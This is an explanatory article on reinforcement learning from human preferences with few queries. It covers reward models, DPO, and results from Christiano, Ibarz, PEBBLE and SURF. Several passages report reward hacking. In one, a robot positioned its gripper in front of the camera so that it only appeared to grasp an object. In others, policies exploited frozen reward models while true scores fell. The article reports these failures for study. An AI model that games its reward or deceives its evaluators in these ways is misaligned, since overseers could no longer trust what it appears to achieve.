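# Learning from few human preference queries: when a policy converges to what people want

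## How comparisons train a policy, and what it means to converge

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Somebody has to write the formula for that reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how. People can easily recognise a good summary or a clean backflip, for example, but struggle to define one. In RLHF, a person instead compares two examples of behaviour and says which is better, and the system learns from the answers. Developers have used it on simulated robots, video games and most of the well-known chatbots.

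Every answer takes a person's time, so it matters how few are enough. But training can look finished long before the system does what the person wanted.

A system's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick its next action or words, and training changes this rule. *True reward* is the score the person would give a piece of behaviour if people could score things consistently. They mostly can't, so RLHF relies on the *preference query*, a request to say which of two behaviours is better. The *query budget* is the total number of these requests a project can make.

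*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for much of the later work. Annotators watched pairs of *segments*, clips one to two seconds long, and marked one as better, both as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query, but learning an Atari game can take thousands of hours of play, too much for people to grade by hand. The researchers therefore trained a second network, the *reward model*, to predict the annotators' answers, and used its scores as the reward for everything the policy did. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Three processes ran in parallel: the policy trained on the reward model's scores, the algorithm sent pairs of clips from that training to a person, and the reward model was refitted to all the answers so far.

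### From answers to a reward model

A reward model outputs scores, while the data contain only choices. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the chance that a person prefers option 1, with reward R₁, to option 2, with reward R₂:

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = σ(R₁ − R₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Chess ratings work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. For a video segment, R is the sum of the rewards at each step.

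That sum is an assumption about how people judge clips. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes instead that people judge a clip by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones available, so they may prefer a good move from a bad position to a poor move from a good one.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the formula gives high probability to the answers people actually gave. The penalty for each answer is the *cross-entropy loss*:

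loss = −log σ(R of the preferred option − R of the rejected option)

The loss is 0.11 if the model gave the person's choice a 90% chance, and 2.30 if it gave that choice a 10% chance. Training lowers the total loss over all the answers. Christiano and colleagues split ties evenly between the two options, discarded pairs that nobody could compare, and assumed that one answer in ten was random. They added the last assumption because the formula alone predicts that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the difference in reward grows, while people keep making mistakes at a steady rate.

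Only differences in reward enter the formula. Adding 10 points to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of reward. This ambiguity is harmless because, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization*, two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt have the same optimal policy. Having too few answers is worse, because it leaves unclear which behaviour is better.

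### Two routes from answers to a policy

The older route runs reinforcement learning against the reward model. For language models, developers subtract a penalty from the score, so that training maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy in training and π₀ is the reference policy, usually the same language model after it has learned from examples of good answers but before any preference training. The KL divergence is the average, over responses that π writes, of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), which measures how much more likely π is than π₀ to give response y to prompt x. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. If the policy moves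 too far from π₀, its score can keep rising while people's true preference for its responses stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

The newer route, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy takes the reference policy's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward r. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is why nobody uses the formula directly. But it also runs backwards, giving the reward in terms of the policy:

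r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one response's reward from another's. Write s(y) for β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). The DPO loss for one answer is then

loss = −log σ(s(preferred response) − s(rejected response))

This is the reward model's loss with the policy replacing the reward model. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the largest changes for pairs that the current policy ranks the wrong way round. The KL penalty is still present through β and π₀. DPO saves a good deal of computing and engineering, but it learns from the same answers under the same assumption about people, so on its own it doesn't solve the problem of having too few answers.

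### Three meanings of convergence

People who train these systems use "converged" in at least three ways. Training has *settled* when the loss and the scores stop changing. The policy is *optimal for the reward model* when no other policy would score higher on it after subtracting the KL penalty. The policy is *near-optimal for the person* when its true reward is close to the best achievable. Policy convergence, the outcome that matters here, means near-optimal for the person. Neither the loss curve nor the score curve measures the true reward.

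With few comparisons, training for longer only brings the policy closer to one that still differs from what people want. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) shows this for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. For both methods, the error from unfinished optimisation shrinks exponentially with the number of training steps, but the error from having only n comparisons doesn't depend on the number of steps.

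Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, similarly separate sampling noise from reward model error in the gap between a policy's measured score and its true score. Testing on more prompts, or sampling more responses to each, reduces the sampling noise but not the reward model's own error. They bound this error by the reward model's typical error on its training data multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient equals 1 when the policy produces the same mix of responses to the same mix of prompts as the training data, and it grows as the policy moves away from that mix, so a small reward model error can become large just because the policy has changed.

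The standard measure of failure is the *suboptimality gap*, the true reward of the best policy minus that of the learned one. Papers define this gap differently, which matters when comparing their results. Nika and colleagues average over prompts, while Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, take the worst prompt, a much stricter test. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, include the KL penalty in the value of both policies, so their "best" policy is one that stays near the reference.

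*Regret* is the sum of the gap over every round of learning. If a policy loses 1.4 points a round for ten rounds and then becomes optimal, its regret stays at 14, while the average per round keeps falling and reaches 0.14 after a hundred rounds. Proofs often establish convergence by showing that average regret goes to zero. *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback* (2025) shows that it does so at a rate of √(log T / T) over T rounds. The guarantee covers the average, so the policy can still occasionally be bad.

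### A reward that fits every answer and picks the wrong policy

Suppose a person judges a walking robot on speed and smoothness, and the true reward is 1 × speed + 0.8 × smoothness. In two queries, the person prefers behaviour (3, 1), with speed 3 and smoothness 1, to (1, 1) and to (2, 2). Suppose also that a reward model has learned the weights 1 and 0.1, so it gives smoothness almost no weight.

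| Behaviour (speed, smoothness) | True reward | Reward with weights 1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| (1, 1) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| (2, 2) | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Policy A (5, 0) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Policy B (4, 3) | 6.4 | 4.3 |

Both sets of weights rank the two answered pairs correctly. But policy A scores higher under the learned weights and policy B scores higher under the true ones, so a policy that is optimal for the learned reward model has a suboptimality gap of 1.4.

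The error can't be detected from the loss, which over the two answers is 0.47 for the wrong weights and 0.73 for the true ones. The person's choice of (3, 1) over (2, 2) gained only 0.2 points of true reward, but the loss falls whenever the model makes that choice look more clear-cut. Lowering the weight on smoothness has this effect, and an even lower weight would fit the answers better still.

A KL penalty reduces the harm from training on the wrong weights but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the starting policy picks A and B equally often and β is 1. After training, the policy picks A about 67% of the time, which raises its gap from 0.7 to 0.94. It is now worse than when it started, even though its score on the reward model has gone up.

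One more well-chosen query is enough to settle whether the policy should choose A or B. If the person compares the two and prefers B, the weights 1 and 0.1 have the order wrong, and their total loss rises to 1.57, against 0.95 for the true weights. With the speed weight held at 1, the first two answers allow any smoothness weight below 1, and the new answer narrows the range to between 1/3 and 1. Every weight in that range ranks B above A, so the policy can be right before the reward model is. People sometimes answer wrongly, however. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this person would pick A about one time in five, so a careful designer would ask more than once. Researchers try to find queries like this one through active query selection, which means choosing queries by how informative their answers should be.

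Das and colleagues use the same problem in a proof about choosing prompts at random. In their example, the better response scores higher on one feature for every prompt except one, where it scores lower on that feature and much higher on a second. If the query budget is small relative to the number of prompts, random selection will probably miss the exception. The fitted reward then puts all its weight on the first feature, so it ranks the responses correctly for every prompt the annotator saw but ranks the worse response higher for the exception.

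### What makes a budget low

How many queries count as few depends on the task. In the robot example, two answers were too few and three could be enough, because there were only two weights to learn and two policies to choose between. Christiano and colleagues came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on their simulated robots with 700 answers, but 5,500 fell short on some Atari games. The useful test is whether the reward functions that fit all the answers lead to the same policy. With few queries, many reward functions fit, and usually some of them lead to different policies.

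Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study rewards with d unknown weights and find that the error in the weights shrinks roughly as √(d/n) after n comparisons. Keeping the same error with twice as many weights therefore takes about twice as many comparisons, and halving the error takes about four times as many. This rate applies only to the directions the comparisons explore. Zhu and colleagues also construct a case with four possible actions in which a policy that maximizes the best-fitting reward keeps an average gap of at least 0.1 however large n becomes.

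Pretraining leaves less to learn from comparisons. A reward model for text normally begins as a copy of a language model with one new layer on top, so it has features for tone, topic and grammar before it sees any comparisons. Zhu and colleagues analyse a simplified setting in which only the weights of that last layer are learned. The policy also begins as a language model that can write fluent answers, so it needs comparisons only to choose among them, whereas the robots of 2017 began with random movements.

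### Why programs often answer the questions

A person's true reward is known only in invented examples. To find out how well a policy suits a real person, researchers have to show that person more behaviour and ask again. This uses more of the time they were trying to save, and it yields an opinion rather than a measurement of the gap between the policy and what the person wants. When Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do backflips, no reward function for backflips existed, so people had to judge the result by watching it.

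Most experiments on small budgets therefore use a *simulated annotator*. Researchers take a task that already has a reward, such as a game score, and hide the reward from the policy. A program answers each query by picking the clip with the higher hidden reward. At the end, the researchers measure exactly how much of that reward the policy earned and compare it with a policy trained on the reward directly. Simulated answers take no human time, so researchers can also repeat runs. Christiano and colleagues averaged three to five runs for each result with simulated answers, but had only one run for each task with human answers. Their program never misjudged a clip, however, so a budget that is enough in simulation may be too small with people.

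## Robots and Atari games taught with 350 to 5,500 comparisons

Before 2017, researchers taught programs through comparisons on small problems, such as robots with four degrees of freedom and important features specified in advance. Christiano and colleagues moved to simulated bodies with dozens of degrees of freedom, and to Atari games where the policy's only input was pixels. They also showed people short clips instead of whole runs. Their experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work, but less than ten times as much human time.

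### How the system picked its questions

New answers kept changing the reward while the policy was learning from it, so Christiano and colleagues used policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and work fairly well when the reward changes. On Atari, they trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 answers so that older answers wouldn't outweigh those about new behaviour.

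The reward model was an *ensemble* of three networks, and the reward was the average of their rescaled outputs. Each network trained on its own random resample of the answers, in which some answers appeared several times and others not at all. Networks trained this way tend to make similar predictions about clips like those people have already judged, and different predictions elsewhere. The algorithm used this *ensemble disagreement* to choose queries. It drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, used each network to predict the chance that a person would prefer the first clip, and sent people the pairs whose predictions had the highest variance. Predictions of 90%, 50% and 10%, for example, have a variance of 0.11. If all three predictions were 50%, the variance would be zero and the algorithm would skip the pair.

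Assuming that one answer in ten is random also limits how much a single careless answer can distort the fit to a small data set. The assumption changes a predicted chance P to 0.9P + 0.05, which never falls below 5%, so one answer can add at most 3.0 to the loss. Under the plain Bradley-Terry formula, one careless click on an obvious pair could add far more.

Queries came quickly at first and then more slowly. On the robots, a quarter of them concerned the random movements of an untrained policy. After T frames of training, the rate was 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000) of its starting value, so it halved by two million frames and fell to a third by four million. Christiano and colleagues wanted a usable reward model from the start, but they had to save some queries for behaviour that hadn't appeared yet. The schedule seems to matter little. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) compared falling, rising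 and constant rates with the same total number of queries in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for this kind of learning, and found no big gain from varying the rate in most tasks.

### Results by budget

The robot experiments covered eight tasks in a physics simulator, including hopping, walking, swimming and balancing a pole. An episode normally ends when the robot falls over, which gives the policy information about the task before anyone has answered a question. Christiano and colleagues therefore let episodes continue after a fall and added a penalty for falling to the hidden reward. They also dropped the usual penalty for large torques, because people can't see torque in a video.

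The robot experiments used 350, 700 and 1,400 simulated answers to preference queries. With 700, the policies nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight tasks, though training was less stable. With 1,400, they did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward. A learned reward model tends to assign reward to any behaviour that usually leads to high reward, so the policy may get useful signals earlier, an effect called *reward shaping*.

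The Atari games were harder than the robot tasks. With 3,300 simulated answers, the policies for BeamRider and Pong matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning. The policies for Seaquest and Qbert learned more slowly but eventually got near that level. The policies for Space Invaders and Breakout improved a good deal but never reached it.

The number of answers is only part of the explanation. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, repeated the experiment with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action and usually takes the best one. These are the game scores with simulated answers:

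| Game | Policy gradient, 3,300 answers | Policy gradient, 5,500 answers | DQN, 3,400 answers | DQN, 6,800 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Qbert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |

In Enduro, a racing game, the policy-gradient algorithm scored nothing at either budget, because a policy that drives at random hardly ever overtakes a car. DQN scored 1,400 with about the same number of answers. Doubling DQN's budget raised the score in three games and lowered it in two, which may be noise, since each setting had only three runs. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the reward model needed more answers, because the learning algorithm may have limited the score instead.

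Christiano and colleagues also taught three new behaviours by answering the queries themselves. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 queries in under an hour. (PEBBLE, a 2021 algorithm, needed only 50.) According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated practice, and a reward that staff spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant flip. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 queries, and a policy for Enduro learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. An independent reproduction on GitHub, also called *learning from human preferences*, repeated the Enduro result with human answers.

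Christiano and colleagues saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of human answers further, because answers were already cheap. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 answers cost about $36, while the computing cost about $25. The $36 estimate depends on contractors being able to answer each question in four seconds.

### People compared with programs

On every robot except Ant, human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. The contractors followed written instructions, which mostly matched the true reward, rather than their own tastes. For the hopping robot, they were to prefer the clip in which it moved further right, with height as the tie-breaker. For Ant, a walking robot, the instructions put standing upright first and speed second. Human answers clearly beat simulated ones there, apparently because this rule shaped the behaviour better than the true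 reward's small bonus for staying upright, so the result owes as much to the instructions as to human judgement.

On Atari, 5,500 human answers often did about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human answers helped less because people made mistakes, contractors working on the same run judged differently, and they worked in bursts, which concentrated the answers on whatever the policy was doing at the time. With human answers, the Qbert policy never cleared the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, people tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and the policy ended up better than one trained with the same algorithm on the real score.

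Rewarding progress can also produce unwanted behavior. In Pong and Breakout, Ibarz and colleagues' annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy sometimes let the ball past to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game full of traps, they penalized deaths, which the game's score ignores, and the policy became passive. The annotators also mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs. Errors at that rate made little difference in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

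A policy can also learn to fool the people judging it. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. More answers from the same camera angle would have reinforced this behavior. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding lines to the scene that helped people judge depth.

More recent comparisons of human and simulated answers are also mixed. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 78.6 with simulated answers and 75.5 with human ones across seven robot data sets, though on one walking data set the score fell from 108 to 91. Random errors can do much more harm. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (*Residual Reward Models*, 2025) flipped 10% of the answers in a simulated button-pressing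 task and found that an existing preference-based method succeeded only 16% of the time, against 100% for training on the true reward. One likely reason is that people mostly err on closely matched pairs, where a wrong answer does little harm, while random flips also affect the obvious ones.

### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues ran *ablations*, experiments that remove one component and keep the rest, to find out which parts of the method mattered. The ablations used 700 simulated answers for each robot task and about 5,500 for each Atari game.

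Asking all the questions at the start of training worked badly. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. An untrained Pong player loses nearly every point, so its clips show many misses and almost no scoring. A reward model fitted to those clips learns that missing the ball is bad, but not that winning a rally is better than prolonging it. Only questions about the policy's later behaviour could correct this, and all the questions have already been used by then.

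Ibarz and colleagues also took the reward model from their most successful run, after all 6,800 answers, froze it and trained a new policy on it from scratch. This did not work significantly better in any game than learning the reward model and policy together, even though the new policy had a fully trained reward model from its first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it worked much worse. The policy found loopholes in the reward model, so the predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed. When people keep answering during training, they see such behaviour as soon as it becomes common and can mark it down. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models. The problem persists in newer work. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that learns its rewards from demonstrations and then freezes them. On a hopping robot,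 its performance peaked halfway through training and then steadily declined.

Christiano and colleagues would also have needed far more comparisons to get the same results on the robots if they had used single frames instead of clips. Longer clips taught the reward model more per question but less per frame, and people needed some time to understand even the shortest clip. The researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to the clip. Adikari and colleagues found something similar with 300 simulated answers per objective on a running robot. Training on single steps or 35-step clips progressed faster at first, but training on 50-step clips overtook both and kept improving.

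Another ablation replaced comparisons with exact scores for each clip. On the robots, comparisons worked much better, even though scores contain more information. This is probably because the size of the rewards varies so widely that a network struggles to predict it. On Atari, neither was consistently better.

### Disagreement or random choice

In the ablation with random queries, Christiano and colleagues report that selecting queries by disagreement made performance worse in some tasks. They call this selection method a crude approximation. Disagreement measures the networks' uncertainty about an answer, not how much the answer would improve the policy. For instance, three networks may disagree strongly about which of two falls is worse, even though a good policy will never fall. The researchers would have preferred to choose queries by the expected value of the information, but left that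 to later work.

Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble because it did no better than random choice in their Atari games and slowed updates to the reward model. Lee and colleagues, however, found that choosing uncertain pairs beat random choice on a four-legged walking robot, even though the uncertain pairs included more ties, which one would expect to be less informative.

The size of the budget may explain part of the conflict. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, varied how many random queries the system asked before it started choosing queries by disagreement. On a running robot, with 50 initial queries, choosing by disagreement scored 41.6 and choosing at random scored 34.2. The advantage was smaller with 25 or 100 initial queries. They suggest that 25 answers are too few to train an ensemble whose disagreements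 are informative, while 100 are enough to train a good reward model without selecting queries by disagreement. If that is right, the method is least reliable when comparisons are scarcest. Adikari and colleagues also got only a modest gain from picking uncertain pairs out of a pool ten times larger, and a bigger one from using longer clips.

### Starting from demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues tried to reduce the number of comparisons needed by giving the policy a better start. They argued that a policy exploring at random produces clips that look much alike, so people can't convey much by choosing between them. They also argued that comparisons carry only a few hundred bits of information per hour, since each choice between two options is worth at most one bit and they expected 750 answers an hour. An expert who plays at 15 actions a second, with 18 actions to choose from, could in principle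 convey about 60 bits a second, though real play is far more predictable and so conveys less.

For each of nine Atari games, the policy first learned to imitate three to nine recorded playthroughs by an expert. People or programs then compared clips of its play. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the recordings stayed in the training data, and an extra term in the loss favoured the expert's actions. In some runs the system also generated comparisons automatically, by pairing clips of the early policy with clips of the expert and marking the expert's as better. It added two of these for each of the first 500 queries.

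Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level. The benefit was concentrated in a few games:

- In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone led to no progress at all.
- In Qbert, 1,133 answers with demonstrations beat 6,800 without.
- In Enduro, demonstrations did harm, because the expert wasn't very good at it.

A fifth of the recordings, typically a single playthrough, was enough to improve performance significantly. With about 1,000 comparisons, the policy beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. The comparisons also allowed it to outperform the expert. In Pong, the expert lost by an average of 8 points, while the trained policy won by 19. In Private Eye, however, comparisons made the policy worse than pure imitation unless the system also used the free answers.

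Even with 6,800 answers, demonstrations and the free labels, the policies fell short of the same algorithm trained on the true score in seven of the nine games. They scored 35,000 against its 106,000 in Hero, and 500 against 12,400 in Seaquest. Seaquest rewards a submarine for shooting enemies and, far more, for bringing divers to the surface, but the policy never learned to surface, partly because the experiment's design left only a small penalty for running out of air. Comparisons also convey the size of a reward badly, because a person who prefers 11 points to 10 gives the same answer as one who prefers 100 to 10. The reward model can learn the difference only if its training data happens to include pairs that link the values in between.

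How a system combines demonstrations with comparisons also matters. In the button-pressing task, Cao and colleagues learned a reward from demonstrations, then tried to correct it with comparisons. Success stalled at 20% when they retrained the same network, but reached 100% when they left the first reward unchanged and trained a second network to add a correction to it. The first reward can also come from a rough formula or a language model, and these worked better than demonstrations when queries were scarce. With 500 simulated answers instead of 5,000, the formula and language model versions both kept success rates of at least 85%, while PEBBLE fell below 60%. A rough formula also beat PEBBLE in a trial with 400 human answers, although the five volunteers could see each clip's total reward as they chose.

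## Fewer comparisons through early exploration and reused experience

Demonstrations give a policy a better start, but somebody has to record them, and good ones are often too expensive to get. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, tried to give the policy a better start without an expert. Their algorithm changes the 2017 method in two main ways: the robot explores by itself before anyone answers a question, and the policy keeps learning from old experience, which the 2017 method threw away.

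### Exploring before the first question

An untrained robot mostly twitches on the spot or falls over, which is why the earliest comparisons convey so little. PEBBLE therefore spends the first 10,000 steps exploring, with no human answers at all. During this phase the policy earns an *intrinsic reward*, which the program calculates without knowing the task:

reward for state s = log(distance from s to its k-th nearest neighbour among the states visited so far)

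A state is the list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, that describes the robot at one moment. If the robot has often been in a similar state, the k-th nearest neighbour is close and the reward is low. An unfamiliar state has only distant neighbours, so the reward is higher. The logarithm keeps a few very unusual states from dominating, since doubling the distance always adds 0.69 to the reward.

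The formula is a practical substitute for *state entropy*, which is high when the robot spreads its time evenly over many different states. Calculating entropy exactly would require the probability of every state, which nobody can compute for a body with dozens of joints and speeds. Distances between neighbouring states give a usable estimate because they are shorter where the robot visits more often.

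The robot tries many kinds of movement before people start answering queries, so they can compare a roll with a step, which gives the reward model more information than a comparison of two twitches.

### Relabelling old experience

The policy-gradient algorithms of 2017 discard each batch of experience after learning from it, so they need a lot of practice. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an *off-policy* algorithm, which means it can learn from what earlier versions of the policy did. SAC stores the state, action, reward and next state of every step in a *replay buffer* and trains on these records repeatedly.

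The stored rewards go out of date when the reward model changes. Suppose people first prefer clips that move forward, and the reward model gives a forward lunge 0.8. They later mark down the fall that follows, and the refitted model gives the same lunge −0.5. The buffer now holds 0.8 for lunges made before the update and −0.5 for those made after it. SAC trains a network to estimate the long-run reward of each action. That network would have to fit both values, so the policy would still get credit for lunges that people had already marked down.

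PEBBLE fixes this by using the new reward model to overwrite every stored reward in the buffer after each update. The stored states and actions are still valid because the robot's body and the laws of physics haven't changed. Relabelling takes some computing but no human time. It also turns the records from the exploration phase into ordinary training data by replacing their novelty reward with a learned one.

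Lee and colleagues also changed how the algorithm picks its questions. From a large random batch, it takes the pairs whose predicted answer has the highest entropy:

entropy = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P)

This is 0.69 when P, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip, is 50%, and 0.33 when P is 90%. Unlike the 2017 rule, this one favours pairs for which all the networks predict a 50% chance.

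### Results with a scripted teacher

The main experiments used a scripted teacher, or simulated annotator, and averaged results over ten runs. The three locomotion tasks were Cheetah, which runs, and Walker and Quadruped, which walk on two and four legs. PEBBLE had budgets of 400, 700 or 1,400 queries. The older method, which the researchers rebuilt with PPO, a newer policy-gradient algorithm, had 1,400 or 2,100 queries.

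With 1,400 queries, PEBBLE performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward in all three tasks. The older method didn't match PPO trained on the true reward, even with more queries. At four seconds an answer, 1,400 queries would take a person about an hour and a half. On Walker and Cheetah, the queries came in ten sessions of 140, with a session every 20,000 steps.

That comparison changes several things at once, so Lee and colleagues also tested the parts separately on Quadruped, with 1,400 queries:

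- Relabelling improved performance significantly by itself.
- Adding exploration made learning faster and the final policy better.
- Choosing uncertain pairs, by entropy or by disagreement, beat random choice here but brought no extra gain on Walker or Cheetah.
- As in 2017, longer clips worked better than single steps.

Adding exploration to the older method also improved its performance on Quadruped and Walker, so the benefit isn't specific to PEBBLE. But the older method still couldn't reuse the exploration data to train its policy.

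PEBBLE needed far more answers for robot arms. On six tasks from Meta-world, a benchmark of simulated manipulation, it again matched SAC trained with the true reward, but it used budgets of 2,500 to 10,000 queries on four tasks and 25,000 to 50,000 on the other two, opening a drawer and sweeping an object into place. A person would need about 55 hours to give 50,000 answers. PEBBLE's reputation for needing few comparisons therefore comes mostly from its results on locomotion.

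### The 50-query backflip

Lee and colleagues also answered the queries themselves for some behaviours, watching one-second clips for at most an hour. A cart learned to swing a pole round and a one-legged robot learned to backflip from 50 queries each, and Quadruped learned to wave a front leg from 200. They could get it to wave different legs or spin in either direction, which is decent evidence that their answers steered the behaviour.

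They also used human answers to correct a bad reward. Walker had earned the maximum score on the benchmark's own reward while walking on only one leg, but after 200 answers it walked on both.

The backflip result shows that 50 queries can be enough, but not how often they would be or whether someone outside the laboratory could do the same. The people answering had designed the algorithm, knew exactly what they wanted to see, and judged the result by eye. Christiano and colleagues had needed 900 queries for their backflip, but different people taught it with a different learning algorithm, so the two numbers don't amount to a measured 18-fold reduction.

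### Letting the reward model answer some questions

PEBBLE gets more out of the robot's experience. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) left PEBBLE unchanged and tried to learn more from people's answers by adding two kinds of training data that require no further answers.

*Pseudo-labels are* answers supplied by the reward model instead of a person. The replay buffer contains many more pairs of clips than people will judge. SURF runs the reward model on a sample of these pairs. If the model predicts with at least 99% probability (99.9% for some tasks) that a person would prefer one clip, SURF adds that prediction to the training data as though a person had made the choice. By the Bradley-Terry formula, these thresholds correspond to reward differences of 4.6 and 6.9 between the clips. Every training batch contains four times as many unjudged pairs as judged ones, because many of the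 unjudged pairs fall below the threshold.

*Temporal cropping* creates more training examples from the comparisons people have already answered. The algorithm cuts a shorter stretch out of each clip, starting at random points, and keeps the original answer, because someone who prefers one clip will probably still prefer it after both are trimmed slightly. Both stretches must have the same length, since the model adds up the reward over the steps and a longer stretch could score higher just by having more steps.

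Park and colleagues used a scripted teacher and five runs per task. The savings were large:

| Task | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Window Open (robot arm) | 400 | SURF matched SAC with the true reward; PEBBLE was far behind and had needed 2,500 in its own paper |
| Walker | 50, 100, 200 and 400 | SURF beat PEBBLE at every budget, by most at 50 and 100 |
| Walker, seen only through images | 200 | SURF performed about as well as an algorithm trained on the true reward |

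SURF beat PEBBLE on all six robot-arm tasks and matched SAC with the true reward on four of them. On Walker with 100 queries, pseudo-labels and cropping each helped alone and helped more together. Among other ways of multiplying the data, randomly scaling the states gave a smaller gain than cropping, and adding random noise to them made the results worse.

### Confident and wrong

A pseudo-label contains no new information about the person. If the reward model is wrong about a pair, training it on its own answer reinforces the error. Park and colleagues set the threshold high for this reason, and performance fell when they lowered it to 95%.

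A high threshold can't catch every error, though. In the robot example, the true reward was 1 × speed + 0.8 × smoothness, but the reward model had learned weights of 1 and 0.1. Suppose one behaviour has speed 10 and smoothness 0, and another has speed 4 and smoothness 10. Their learned rewards are 10 and 5, so the model predicts a 99.3% chance that the person prefers the faster behaviour, which is high enough for a pseudo-label. But their true rewards are 10 and 12, so the person would choose the smoother behaviour 88% of the time.

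The reward model can also reach high confidence from small differences in reward. Its output for each step lies between −1 and 1, but the differences between two clips add up over their steps. With 50-step clips, an average difference of 0.09 per step is enough for 99% confidence.

*STRAPPER* (2023) describes another source of error, a "similarity trap" in which a small change to a clip can change the right answer. A gripper that just catches a handle looks almost the same as one that just misses it. Methods like SURF borrow from image recognition the assumption that a slightly altered example keeps its label, as a photograph of a cat does, but this is less reliable for behaviour. Self-training can then improve predictions on easy pairs while making those on similar pairs worse. Similarly, if the person preferred a clip because of its last few steps, a crop that leaves them out may get the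 wrong label.

*LEASE* (2024) adds another filter, which uses the reward model's uncertainty to help decide which generated labels to keep. This should remove some bad labels, but it will still keep those with errors that no available confidence measure detects.

### Teachers who make mistakes

The scripted teachers in the PEBBLE and SURF experiments never erred. The three PEBBLE researchers and Anca Dragan built the B-Pref benchmark partly to find out what happens when they do. Lee and colleagues started from a Bradley-Terry teacher and added adjustable flaws:

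P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = σ(β × (weighted reward of clip 1 − weighted reward of clip 2))

The number β sets how consistently the teacher picks the better clip. At zero the answers are random, and as β grows they become perfectly consistent. The weights control how much the teacher favours the end of a clip. Six teachers resulted, five of them with one flaw or habit each:

| Teacher | How it answers |
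|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stochastic | Picks at random with Bradley-Terry chances, at β = 1 |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Refuses a pair if neither clip is good enough |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the clips are close |
| Myopic | Counts each step 10% less than the one after it |

For the myopic teacher, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight. The thresholds for skipping and for calling ties rise as the policy improves, so a clip that was acceptable early in training may not be later.

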